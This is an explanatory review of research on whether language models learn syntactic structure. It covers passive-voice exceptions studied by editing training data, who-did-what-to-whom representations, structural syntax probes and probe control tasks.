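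Ambridge and Blything compared ratings from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with those of 48 students at the University of Liverpool. After some practice with a five-point scale, the model was given pairs like "Someone barked the dog" and "Someone made the dog bark" and rated how acceptable each was as a description of the same event. For each verb, Ambridge and Blything subtracted one rating from the other, so that a general tendency to rate sentences with rare verbs lower would cancel out. The model's differences correlated with the students' at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.84 for the sentences with "made" and 0.90 for those without it.

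The same model, davinci2, got only 59% of Dentella and colleagues' questions right, but the two results are compatible. Dentella and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, where a bias towards "yes" lowers the score. A constant bias doesn't affect a correlation, because a model that rates everything one point too high still ranks the verbs in the right order. Ambridge and Blything also showed the model both sentences, which Hu and Levy found makes the task easier.

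A high correlation doesn't establish that the model analyses anything. Earlier studies found that the more often people say "made someone laugh" rather than "laughed someone", the worse the second sounds to them. Those frequencies are in the training text, so a model that stored how often each verb appears in each construction could reproduce much of the pattern in human judgements. Grouping "made the man laugh" with "makes everybody laugh" takes only a little abstraction.

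Ambridge and Blything therefore tried three invented verbs, which they defined as laughing, falling or disappearing in a particular way. OpenAI had withdrawn the first model by then, so they used a simpler one, davinci-002, and compared surprisals. For all three verbs, the model preferred the form with "made", as in "The magician made the rabbit [verb]" over "The magician [verb] the rabbit". The preference scores were 75.47, 75.64 and 75.49 out of 100.

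Ambridge and Blything call this test informal. "Made" should be the better choice for all three verbs, and they report no invented verb that should accept a direct object, such as one for a way of rolling. A model that chose "made" for every unfamiliar verb would get the same result, and you'd expect its scores to be this close together. The 0.92 therefore supports the claim that models track how people use verbs much better than the 75 supports the claim that they apply a verb's meaning to its grammar.

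Ambridge and Blything's own explanation also differs from a rule-based account. They think that the model represents the sentences it has read, abstracts across them, and treats a new verb like known verbs that occur in similar contexts. They consider this to be what grammar is, and the model itself to be a theory of it. Müller denies that a model is a theory.

### Learning part of the grammar

On a third, partial view, models learn the structure of a construction where the training text gives enough evidence for it, and rely on more superficial cues elsewhere. They may also be able to use what they learn when they write, but not when someone asks them to explain it.

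The removal experiment fits the claim about evidence well, as Misra and Mahowald's models scored 47% with indirect evidence and about 70% with direct evidence. In his lecture, Futrell quotes a similar verdict on his work with Ethan Wilcox and Roger Levy on questions and related sentences, that the models learned sophisticated generalisations but also failed in some cases. Critics say the models fail on further constructions, such as "Which report did the clerk file without reading?", where "which report" is the object of both "file" and "reading". Futrell doubts that these are clear failures.

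The amount of text also matters across languages. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested six models on invented words in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. The number of people who use a language predicted a model's accuracy better than the complexity of the language's grammar did. They tested the forms of words rather than the structure of sentences, so the study supports the partial view only by analogy.

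More direct evidence supports the separation between using grammar and describing it. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model may use "an entirely different system" to answer questions about language from the one it uses to write. Song, Hu and Mahowald's results on 21 models are consistent with this. The models were accurate on grammar both when asked directly and when tested by probability, but their answers gave no sign of drawing on their own probabilities. A model can therefore answer a grammar question correctly without using whatever makes it write grammatically, and may instead be drawing on explanations in grammar books.

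Models' ability to describe grammar may also be catching up with their ability to use it. Murphy and colleagues asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer. In early 2026 they tried the question on current versions of ChatGPT and Claude and found the answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 answered that it depends on whether the verb works like English "please". Futrell and Mahowald warn against relying on single prompts. But stronger models have also drawn accurate syntax trees for some difficult sentences, so language models are not inherently poor at explicit analysis.

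The partial view can sound like a way of being right whatever happens, since any mixture of successes and failures seems to fit it. It has content only if it says in advance where the failures will be. Two kinds of sentence help here:

- "The ledgers were countersigned by the bursar" has rare words in a common construction. The pattern view predicts trouble and the partial view does not.
- "Which report did the clerk file without reading?" has common words in a rare construction. The partial view predicts trouble, and a strong form of the structural view does not.

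*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) questions the practice of testing models for rules, and points out that models produce coherent language without hard-coded ones. Knowledge of grammar may come in degrees. If so, a test with a single right answer will score some partial knowledge as complete failure and some as complete success.

### Birds and airplanes

All of this assumes that linguistic tests are informative when applied to models. In *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models*, Callegari and Simonsen (2026) think that they often are not. Linguists designed tests such as grammaticality judgements to reveal a person's competence. Models don't acquire language as people do, and Callegari and Simonsen argue that models have no competence in the human sense for these tests to reveal. A person and a model may produce similar sentences by different processes, just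 as birds and airplanes fly by different means.

If Callegari and Simonsen are right, neither the low scores in Dentella and colleagues' work nor the high scores in Hu and colleagues' work can show whether models have human-like grammar. Callegari and Simonsen do allow tests of performance, which measure what a model does without any claim about what produces that behaviour.

Some researchers think the distinction between competence and performance applies to models as well as people. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* starts from the fact that people struggle with centre-embedded sentences that their grammar allows. It suggests that a model without the same limits might behave more like the ideal grammar than people do.

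But the structural view doesn't depend on settling this, because a controlled experiment can test how a model works without assuming that it works like a person. Misra and Mahowald changed the training text, kept its length constant and compared the resulting models. They used human ratings only to choose good test sentences. Their conclusion, that phrases like "a few days" help a model to accept "a beautiful five days", would stand even if people learned the construction in some other way. Researchers can also change a model's internal state and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

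Older parsing programs group words into phrases and link each word to its head, yet nobody thinks they have human competence. Whether a language model does this too is therefore a separate question from whether it has human competence.

Some researchers who doubt that models resemble human speakers still use them as research tools. Roni Katzir, who argued that models have no gap between knowledge and performance, co-wrote *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025). The paper uses models as stand-ins for theories in which learners begin with little language-specific knowledge, to examine whether such learners could acquire a given pattern. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise treats models as useful testbeds for linguistic hypotheses, if researchers train them in plausible ways and test them under careful controls.

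The objection is stronger against the way people read ordinary test scores. Teachers know from experience that a pupil who finds the passive in ten sentences can usually find it in the eleventh. They have no such experience with a new model, which may find ten and then miss one that looks easier. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, likewise argues that because designers calibrated intelligence and personality tests on people, a model's score may not measure the same thing as a person's.

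### What each view predicts

The three views differ most on sentences that separate wording from structure. The structural column below gives a strong form of the structural view. Futrell and Mahowald hold a weaker form, since they do not think a model has to describe grammar to have learned it.

| | Pattern view | Structural view | Partial view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | Accuracy drops with rare verbs and collapses with invented ones | Accuracy stays high with any verb, including invented ones | Accuracy stays high in common types of passive and drops in rare types |
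| Internal states | No sentence structure that affects the output | Sentence structure throughout, and changing it changes the output | Structure for common constructions, some of it unused in answers |
| Explicit analysis | Right on textbook sentences, wrong on new ones | Equally good on textbook and new sentences | Often worse than the model's own writing would suggest |
| Misleading wording | The model follows the familiar wording | The model follows the structure | The model follows the structure in common constructions and the wording in rare ones |

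## Passive sentences: rule, exceptions and frequency

The English passive is a good test of these predictions because it has a simple rule and a few exceptions. The object of an active sentence becomes the subject of the passive, so a verb that takes no object, such as "happen", has no passive. This is why the learner's error "was happened" is ungrammatical.

The exceptions are verbs that seem to have an object but resist the rule. "The meeting lasted an hour" is fine, but "An hour was lasted by the meeting" is not. "Cost" and "resemble" behave in much the same way. Speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" even though they have probably never heard it, so lack of exposure alone doesn't seem to explain why they reject the other passives. Leong and Linzen (2026) give this example in *Manipulating language models’ training data to study syntactic constraint learning* and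 point out that only about one utterance in ten is passive and that "defenestrate" is rare. Linguists call this puzzle Baker's paradox.

The two sentences separate several things that a model might have learned:

| What the model has | "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" | "One hour was lasted by the meeting" |
|---|---|---|
| The general rule and nothing else | Accepts | Accepts |
| A list of passives it has seen, or a table of word sequences | Rejects | Rejects |
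| What English speakers have | Accepts | Rejects |

Speakers must learn the exceptions from the language around them, because the exceptions differ between languages. In Kinyarwanda, for example, the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt" is grammatical. Linguists have two main explanations of how English speakers learn the exceptions. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, the more often learners meet a verb in the active and not in the passive, the more firmly they conclude that it has no passive. According to the affectedness hypothesis, verbs work better in the passive when their action changes the state, place or existence of the object. "Last" resists the passive because a meeting that lasts an hour does not change the hour. Both hypotheses correctly predict that "defenestrate" can be passive, since the verb is too rare for learners to infer much from the absence of passives,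 and throwing someone out of a window changes where they are.

In ordinary text, verbs that leave their object unaffected also rarely appear in the passive, so a correlation with human judgements can't separate the effects of meaning and frequency. Leong and Linzen therefore edited the training text and trained new models on it, as Misra and Mahowald did to study constructions like "a beautiful five days".

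Earlier tests of models on the passive mainly covered the general rule. BLiMP contrasts "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina's supervisor" with "Jeffrey's sons are smiled by Tina's supervisor", and GPT-2 tends to give sentences like the second a lower probability. In 2020, Ethan Wilcox and colleagues tested whether small networks could apply what they had learned about a verb in active sentences to passive ones.

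### How people rate the exceptions

Leong and Linzen (2023) began the project with *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, for which they recruited 84 native English speakers in the United States. The study used ten ordinary verbs, such as "hit" and "see", and 18 that linguists had described as resisting the passive. Each verb appeared in five pairs of sentences, one active and one passive, and each participant saw only one sentence from any pair. Participants rated each sentence on a slider from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable", which gave a score from 0 to 100.

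Leong and Linzen calculated each pair's passive drop by subtracting the passive's average score from the active's. The two sentences share all their words except "was" and "by", so how common the verb is has little effect on the drop. In the 2026 analysis, which left out 24 participants who had misjudged too many filler sentences, actives averaged 88.5 and passives 66.4, a drop of 22.1 points.

The drop varied widely between types of verb. It was 61.9 for verbs of duration, like "last". Ordinary action verbs, like "push", also had a drop, of 8.9, perhaps because a passive sounds slightly odd without a context that calls for it. The drop was only 8.4 for verbs like "emit" and "radiate", although linguists had listed them as exceptions. Participants evidently saw little wrong with "A sound was emitted by my machine".

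Even the duration verbs differed from one another. Nearly everybody rejected "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech". With "required", ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and with "took", they spread across the whole scale. Marking each passive right or wrong would miss most of this variation, so Leong and Linzen looked for models that reproduce the size of the drop in acceptability from active to passive.

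### The same measure for a model

A model has no slider, but it assigns every sentence a log probability. Its passive drop is the active sentence's log probability minus the passive's. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Sentence | Words | Log probability | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting lasted one hour | 5 | −25 | −5 |
| One hour was lasted by the meeting | 7 | −49 | −7 |
| A boy dropped the cup | 5 | −25 | −5 |
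| The cup was dropped by a boy | 7 | −35 | −5 |

The passive drop is 24 for the verb "last" (−25 minus −49) and 10 for the verb "drop". Some of each difference comes from length, because the passive always has two more words. Dividing by the number of words removes this effect and reduces the differences to 2 and 0. The 2023 study divided by the number of tokens, and the 2026 study used the totals. "Last" is the exception by both methods.

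Leong and Linzen trained five models from scratch on 100 million words of web pages, about as much text as Misra and Mahowald used. Each model had the design of the smallest GPT-2 and started from different random values. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 76.7% of BLiMP's pairs, only slightly fewer than OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on about 80 times as much text.

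They then compared several predictors with the human ratings, verb by verb:

| Predictor | Correlation with people's passive drop |
|---|---|
| Neural models | 0.91 |
| Trigram model trained on the same text | 0.68 |
| How often the verb is active rather than passive in that text | 0.62 |

The trigram model scored fairly well, but the test sentences suited it. "Was lasted by" is three words long, so a table of three-word sequences can show that it is rare. Leong and Linzen expect that the table would not help with a longer phrase like "was previously lasted in total by".

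The neural models' 0.91 also needs some caution because it is based on averages for each verb. For individual sentences, the correlation was 0.65, while two halves of the human participants agreed at about 0.93. On a wider set of 475 verbs that Ben Ambridge and colleagues had tested in 2016, the verb-level correlation fell to 0.42. Those ratings were noisier, which lowers the best possible correlation, but the models also made clear mistakes, scoring the passives of "serve" and "fit" too low and those of "last" and "lack" too high.

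A more basic limitation is that the ordinary verbs in the main test were all fairly common, so the models had probably seen each of them in the passive many times. A high correlation on "hit" and "last" doesn't show that a model would accept the passive of a rare verb like "defenestrate". Testing that requires verbs whose passive the model has seldom or never seen.

### Making an ordinary verb look like an exception

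To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen took ordinary verbs and deleted most of their passives. In the original text, "drop" has nearly three active sentences with an object for every passive one. "Last" has 723 active sentences and four passives, a ratio of about 181 to 1. The parsing program had counted even those four by mistake, reading the "'s" in "It's lasted 75 years" as "is" instead of "has". To give "drop" the same ratio, the researchers kept 3,253 of its active sentences and 18 of its passives, deleting more than 1,100 passives.

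They did this for "carry", "drop", "hit" and "push", matching each in turn to "last", "cost" and "resemble", and trained five models on each of the 12 edited texts. The edited verb's passive drop rose every time, by 2 to 4 points. If the scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 3 points makes the passive about 20 times less likely relative to the active. The passive drops of the unedited verbs did not change reliably.

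So frequency has an effect, but it explains only part of the difference between verbs. In 11 of the 12 cases, the ordinary verb's drop stayed smaller than that of the exception whose ratio it now shared. In the remaining pair, "hit" and "resemble", the two drops met only because the one for "resemble" had unexpectedly shrunk.

The harshest edit, which left "drop" with 2,746 active sentences and just two passives, is the most informative for the dispute about rules. A model that relied only on each verb's own active and passive counts should have rated "The cup was dropped by a boy" about as bad as a passive with "resembled". The models didn't, which suggests that they carried something over from the passives of other verbs, as a learner with a general rule would. However, the count of two passives may be too low. Leong and Linzen warn that their filter may have missed more complex passives,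 and a phrase like "a cup dropped by a boy", which has no form of "be", would be easy to miss.

### Changing what a verb seems to mean

Affectedness is harder to manipulate because a verb's meaning cannot be edited directly in a text, so Leong and Linzen changed the words around the verb. They replaced "drop" with "last" in active sentences, so that in one of them a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. They also deleted an equal number of the original active sentences with "last" and left its passive sentences unchanged. The verb then occurred in the active as often as before, but more of its objects were things that someone moves, breaks or hits.

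They edited "last", "cost" and "resemble" in this way, altering either 30% or 70% of each verb's active sentences. The passive drop for these verbs fell by an average of 1.25 points at 30% and 2.53 at 70%, while the drop for other verbs fell by less than 0.2. "Cost" and "resemble" accounted for the change, and "last" showed no consistent fall. This is probably because "last" usually has no object, as in "benefits that last longer", so even the stronger edit altered only 9.1% of its occurrences, against 37.3% for "cost" and 46.4% for "resemble".

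This finding changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Testing learning hypotheses using neural networks by manipulating learning data*, Leong and Linzen (2024) concluded that a verb's frequency in the passive matters but its meaning does not. The 2026 version concludes that both matter.

The passive drop is the difference between the active and the passive, so it could also have shrunk because the active got worse rather than because the passive got better. The edit removed many ordinary sentences in which something costs thirty dollars, which may have made "Your book cost thirty dollars" less likely.

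A third experiment avoided these problems by adding a new verb to the training text, always in the active. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 sentences in which the object is strongly affected, such as "The thief robbed the jewelry store", and 2,000 in which it is not, such as "The dog feared the sound of thunder". Leong and Linzen used the new verb in 0 to 2,000 sentences of one kind or the other and trained models on the resulting text. The more often the verb appeared in the active in a model's training text, the larger its passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts.

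The effect of affectedness was weak (p = 0.049) and in the opposite direction to the hypothesis's prediction. Verbs that had appeared with strongly affected objects had a larger passive drop, not a smaller one. In their general discussion, Leong and Linzen reverse the direction of this effect and describe it as support for affectedness, which contradicts their reported results. The comparison is also hard to interpret because they tested each verb only in the kind of sentence it had appeared in during training, so the difference could come from the test sentences and not from what the model had learned about the verb.

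The third experiment also provides evidence about invented verbs, which a pure pattern-matcher should be unable to handle. As the new verb became more frequent in active sentences, the models gave higher probabilities to new sentences containing it, including passives. At around 1,000 occurrences, these probabilities matched those of the same sentences with familiar verbs. The models had never seen the new verb in the passive, so they had no passive to copy. Some of the rise must reflect the word becoming more familiar, which would also raise the probabilities given by a frequency table.

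### Does frequency explain it all?

Leong and Linzen argue that entrenchment and affectedness contribute separately, because they found no sign that the effect of one depends on the other. If that is right, it rules out the simplest frequency account, in which a model only counts each verb's actives and passives. The second experiment held those counts steady, so a model that tracked only the counts should have shown no effect. A model that responds to the kinds of things a verb applies to has learned something about the verb beyond the counts.

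Because the evidence for affectedness has problems, though, the other results make a better case against pure counting. Counts alone predict human judgements much less well than the models do (0.62 against 0.91). "Resemble" has 1,373 active sentences to a single passive, a far more extreme ratio than "last" has, yet both people and models rate its passive as less bad. And "drop" did not behave like "resemble" when it had the same ratio.

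A more elaborate frequency account could still fit this evidence if it counted which words appear near a verb, as well as how often the verb is passive, and treated verbs with similar neighbours alike. But grouping verbs by their typical subjects and objects, and then extending a construction from one verb to another, is not very different from using the abstract pattern that grammarians call a rule.

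A rule with a fixed list of exceptions fits no better. "Drop" would not be on that list, so deleting some of its passives should change nothing. The models behaved as if they had a general pattern for the passive and adjusted it for each verb based on how that verb had been used. People's ratings are graded in a similar way, which is one reason to doubt that "rule" or "frequency" alone describes people or models well.

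Leong and Linzen also suggest that learners may use evidence from competing constructions. "Two hours were required for the meeting" differs by one word from "Two hours were required by the meeting". A learner who often hears the first where the second would also fit may conclude that the second is wrong. Leong and Linzen have not yet tested this by editing a text.

### From small models to large ones

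These experiments need small models because they involve training so many. Leong and Linzen trained 125 models for the two deletion and replacement experiments alone, and each took two days. Retraining a commercial assistant that many times to find out what it learned from "drop" would not be feasible.

A small model can learn both the passive and many of its exceptions from prediction on 100 million words alone, without grammar lessons or a vast memory. Larger models of the same general design have at least as much evidence to learn from.

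Large models may not use the evidence in the same way as small ones. Trillions of words of training text probably include many passive uses of "defenestrated", so a large model could rely on stored examples where a small model has to generalise. More training text also does not reliably bring a model's judgements closer to people's. In Leong and Linzen's 2023 comparison, the models trained on 100 million words had a rank correlation of 0.709 with the human ratings. OpenAI's four versions of GPT-2, trained on about 8 billion words, had correlations between 0.385 and 0.659, and the smallest version had the highest.

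### Tidy passives and real ones

Leong and Linzen built all the sentences in their main test from templates, inserting different verbs into the same slot. Templates give researchers control, but they produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. In *Comparing Natural and Synthetic Structured Data*, Samo and Merlo (2026) used French and Italian passives to examine how much this matters.

They gave models puzzles modelled on the picture grids of Raven's intelligence test. Each puzzle has seven sentences in a fixed order, and the model has to choose the eighth. One of their examples, in English, goes like this:

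| | Question | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Active, two participants | Does the customer pay the bill? | The student gets the prize. |
| Active, one participant | Does the teacher explain? | The car moves. |
| Passive, two participants | Why is the case studied by the lawyer? | The key is found by the boy. |
| Passive, one participant | When was the screen touched? | ? |

The right answer is a passive statement without a by-phrase, such as "The plants were watered". The four wrong answers are a passive with a by-phrase, two active sentences and a question, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The sentences share almost no vocabulary, and the model has to work out the pattern from their structure.

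Samo and Merlo built one set of puzzles from sentences generated with the help of the chatbot DeepSeek and another from real sentences in Universal Dependencies treebanks. A synthetic French answer is "Les données ont été analysées" ("The data were analysed"). A natural one is "Le château est ensuite vendu plusieurs fois" ("The castle is then sold several times"), which has an adverb inside the verb group and more words after the verb.

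Models trained on the synthetic puzzles reached the ceiling on other synthetic puzzles but did not reliably solve the natural ones, while models trained on natural sentences did well on both. The obvious explanation is that if nearly every passive in the training set looks like "The plants were watered", a model can succeed by recognising that pattern. In real Italian, the auxiliary may be "essere" ("be") or "venire" ("come"), and "essere" also appears in sentences that are not passive, so a model has to rely on something more general. The result agrees with Misra and Mahowald's finding that models generally learned a construction better from examples with more varied words.

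So a perfect score on a benchmark built from templates may show that a model has mastered the template rather than the passive. This risk is greatest when the model was trained on the same templates, as Samo and Merlo's was. It is lower for BLiMP and for Leong and Linzen's sentences, because the models had not been trained on them and could not have learned their quirks. But these sentences can still make a task look easier than it is in real text. A program for finding passives in learners' writing, for example, needs to be tested on text written by learners.

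Natural sentences have their own drawbacks. Treebanks are public, so a large model may have been trained on the test sentences, and real sentences differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference caused an error. With templates, designers can anticipate some shortcuts and remove them. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026), which describes the puzzle format in general, includes a set in which the right answer is an active clause with a by-phrase, so a model that treats "by" as the mark of a passive will get it wrong.

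### Who did what to whom

The passive rule also concerns meaning. Someone who knows it understands that "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event as "The lawyer saved the author". "The author saved the lawyer" has the word order of the active sentence but reverses the roles of agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on). In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's internal states for "The lawyer saved the author" are closer to those for the passive sentence or to those for the sentence with reversed roles.

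They used 94 sentences of this kind, in which either person could plausibly have performed the action, and four models trained only to predict words and sentences: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. For GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, they took the internal state at the final full stop, where it can draw on the whole sentence. For BERT, they took the state at a special marker that serves the same purpose. They then measured how similar the states were for each pair of sentences.

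In all four models, the sentence with the roles reversed was closer to the original than the passive paraphrase was. This pattern was weakest in Llama 2, where it held for roughly 77 to 91% of the sentence sets. People who rated the similarity of the sentences judged the paraphrase to be closer.

This result alone is not strong evidence that models ignore roles. "The author saved the lawyer" contains the same words as the original, while the paraphrase adds "was" and "by". The model's state at the full stop also has to help predict the next sentence, and whether the last sentence was active or passive affects whether the text is likely to continue about the author or the lawyer.

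Denning and colleagues ran a harder test with sentences about giving, in 12 structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man". No simple word-order rule identifies the giver and receiver in all 12. They trained a classifier on ten of the structures to decide from the internal states whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two.

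In the preprint of *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. But the classifier used the plain difference between two states, which is an awkward basis for deciding whether they match because its sign depends on which sentence comes first. The published version used the size of the difference and still found only limited evidence of roles in these states.

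The results were different for the attention heads, which determine how much the processing of each word draws on each of the others. In the preprint, a classifier that used a single head in BERT was right 79% of the time, and it did about equally well whether the two sentences had similar or very different structures. In that head, the verb's attention weight was higher for the agent than for the patient in most of the structures, both active and passive. A head that relied on word order alone could not do this. BERT therefore computes who did what to whom at some stage of its processing, even though this information has little influence on its overall summary of the sentence.

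A brain-imaging study points in the same direction, although it tested role reversals in general, not the passive. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", along with versions that swapped the participants. They checked whether sentences that produced similar brain activity also had similar representations in computer models. The language models represented swapped sentences as too similar. For pairs that shared most of their words, the correlation between brain and model similarity was −0.204 for a model that ignores word order, −0.045 for language models on average, and 0.070 for a model that stores each role separately.

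These correlations are tiny, and people's own ratings of sentence similarity had almost no correlation with the same brain data. The ratings are a clearer guide. Similarity measured from the language models' internal representations correlated with them at 0.639. But when Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated at 0.838, higher than any other method they tried. The model that stored roles separately had also relied on GPT-4 to identify them. Fodor and colleagues accept that language models can represent and use roles, but they claim that the models do not build these roles into a summary of the sentence as the brain does. A model with a poor summary may still answer correctly when someone asks who saved whom.

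## Looking for syntax inside the model

The classifier that Denning and colleagues trained to match givers and receivers is a probe. Other researchers have used probes to look for a sentence's whole syntax tree. The pattern view predicts that a model's states contain no sentence structure that affects its output. Testing this takes both experiments that look for structure in the states and experiments that change the states to see whether the output changes.

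### A tree as a set of distances

A language model processes text in layers, and each word has a separate internal state at every layer. In BERT-large, the larger version of Google's BERT, each state is a list of 1,024 numbers. A syntax tree isn't directly visible in these numbers, so researchers looking for one have to decide what would count as a tree.

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the distances between words in a dependency tree, where distance is the number of links on the path between two words. Two words at distance 1 are directly linked, so the full set of distances is enough to redraw the tree, apart from the direction of each link.

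In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" depends on "moves", "cat" depends on "mouse", and "by" and the second "the" depend on "cat". Distance in the tree is therefore quite different from distance in the sentence:

| Pair | Words apart | Links apart |
|---|---|---|
| mouse, moves | 4 | 1 |
| mouse, cat | 3 | 1 |
| cat, moves | 1 | 2 |
| by, moves | 3 | 3 |

The structural probe works as follows.

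1. Run the sentence through the language model, which stays unchanged throughout, and record the state *h* of each word at one layer.
2. For each pair of words *i* and *j*, subtract one state from the other.
3. Multiply the difference by a matrix *B*, which turns the list of numbers into a new and often shorter list of weighted sums.
4. Square the new numbers and add them up. The total is the predicted number of links between the two words.
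5. Adjust *B* until the predictions come as close as possible to the true distances in thousands of annotated sentences.
6. For a new sentence, predict all the distances and draw the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

In symbols, the predicted distance is ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖², and training looks for the *B* that minimises

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) Σ over pairs |links(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

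where *n* is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by *n*² stops long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating.

*B* picks out the part of the state that reflects syntax and ignores the rest. Suppose, as a toy example, that each state has only three numbers: (0, 0, 3) for "mouse", (0, 1, 3) for "cat" and (1, 0, 0) for "moves". The third number might reflect that mice and cats are both animals. It puts "mouse" far from its verb, at a squared distance of 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. If *B* drops the third number, the squared distances become 1 for "mouse" and "moves", 1 for "mouse" and "cat", and 2 for "cat" and "moves", as in the tree.

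Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on the Penn Treebank and measured the share of true links it recovered in new sentences, ignoring the links' direction and labels. They tried it on BERT and ELMo, a slightly older language model.

| Source of the states | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, before it takes context into account | 26.8% |
| No model: link each word to the next | 48.9% |
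| A network of ELMo's size with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The difference of about 17 points between ELMo and the random network is the fairest measure of what a model gains from training on text. The syntactic part of the states was small. Letting *B* produce more than 64 or 128 numbers did not improve the trees.

A related probe predicts how many links separate each word from the root of the tree, which helps to give the links a direction. With BERT-large, it identified the root about nine times in ten. The polar probe (2024) also uses the angle between words. It learns a *B* under which all links of one type, such as those between subjects and verbs, point the same way, so the probe can recover the links' labels and directions as well as distances.

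The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which discusses the original work, suggests why a model trained on prediction might build such a geometry. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food". A model that links "was" to "store" will predict the wrong kind of next sentence. The post also reports the probe's results on sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The predicted trees had errors that no parser would make, such as linking "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together.

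### Where the probe goes wrong

An average score mixes easy links with hard ones, and many links in English join neighbouring words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, therefore examined which links the structural and polar probes miss. They used layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and trained the probes on 11,827 sentences from an English treebank of web text. They tested them on other sentences from the treebank and on 80,000 sentences that they generated to separate the possible causes of error:

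- "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves" puts nouns between the subject and its verb.
- "The mouse quickly and silently moves" puts the same kind of distance between them without any nouns.
- "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" nests clauses inside one another.
- "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" adds depth but keeps each subject next to its verb.

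Distance between words reduced accuracy the most. In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe.

The probes' advantage also depended on depth in the tree. Over the whole treebank, they did far better than guessing from word order and far better than the raw states (the same procedure without *B*). But when the head was ten links below the root, they did no better than the raw states.

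Nearby nouns also caused errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe was wrong more often than right, typically linking the verb to both nouns. Suppose it predicts distances of 0.8 for "cat" and "moves", 0.9 for "mouse" and "moves", and 1.1 for "mouse" and "cat". The minimum spanning tree takes the two shortest links, which join "moves" to both nouns, and leaves out the third because it would close a loop. The errors were more common when both nouns were singular or both were plural, so that either could be the subject. They were also more common when the verb had the wrong form.

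How predictable the words were had little effect on the probe's accuracy in either the treebank sentences or the generated ones. To check this, Diego-Simón and colleagues used a classifier to predict the probe's successes from distance, depth and surprisal together, and surprisal again contributed little.

This last result favours the structural view. If the links that probes find came only from frequent word sequences, they should be harder to find between unexpected words. The advantage over raw states and word order also favours the structural view. The pattern view predicts the effects of distance and nearby nouns, since a system that relies on local sequences would link "moves" to "cat".

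But the errors may come partly from the probe. Even GPT-2, which is older and smaller than Mistral-7B, usually chose the right verb form in the agreement test that Futrell and Mahowald report, so a model can apparently track a subject across another noun. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short links. They add that a model might store syntax in a form that weighted sums cannot recover. Mistral and Llama also read from left to right, so their state for "mouse" contains nothing about the verb that follows. There were somewhat fewer of these errors with BERT, which uses the words on both sides.

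High scores on the nested sentences can be misleading. "Fox" and "protects" are the most deeply nested pair in their sentence, but they are also adjacent. The probes found such pairs more easily than the outer ones, and the raw states did just as well on them. Success on adjacent words is therefore weak evidence of tree structure, even when the words are deeply nested.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

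A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to parse from the annotated sentences and use the language model's states only to identify the words. For example, it could learn that "the" depends on a following noun even if the language model never uses that fact.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Alongside the real task, they gave the probe a task with no linguistic content. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always be number 7 and "runs" always number 31. A probe can only succeed at this by memorising the assignments. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo's first layer:

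| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums only) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra tenth of a point on real tags tells us almost nothing, because it could memorise nearly any labelling.

The results were worse for finding each word's head. The control task attached each word to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last, choosing at random once for each word and keeping that choice in every sentence. A neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on real heads and 93.0% on the random ones. A simpler probe scored 89.0% on real heads and 82.4% on random ones.

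Control tasks can also reverse a conclusion about where a model stores grammar. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech tagging than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have tagged better simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

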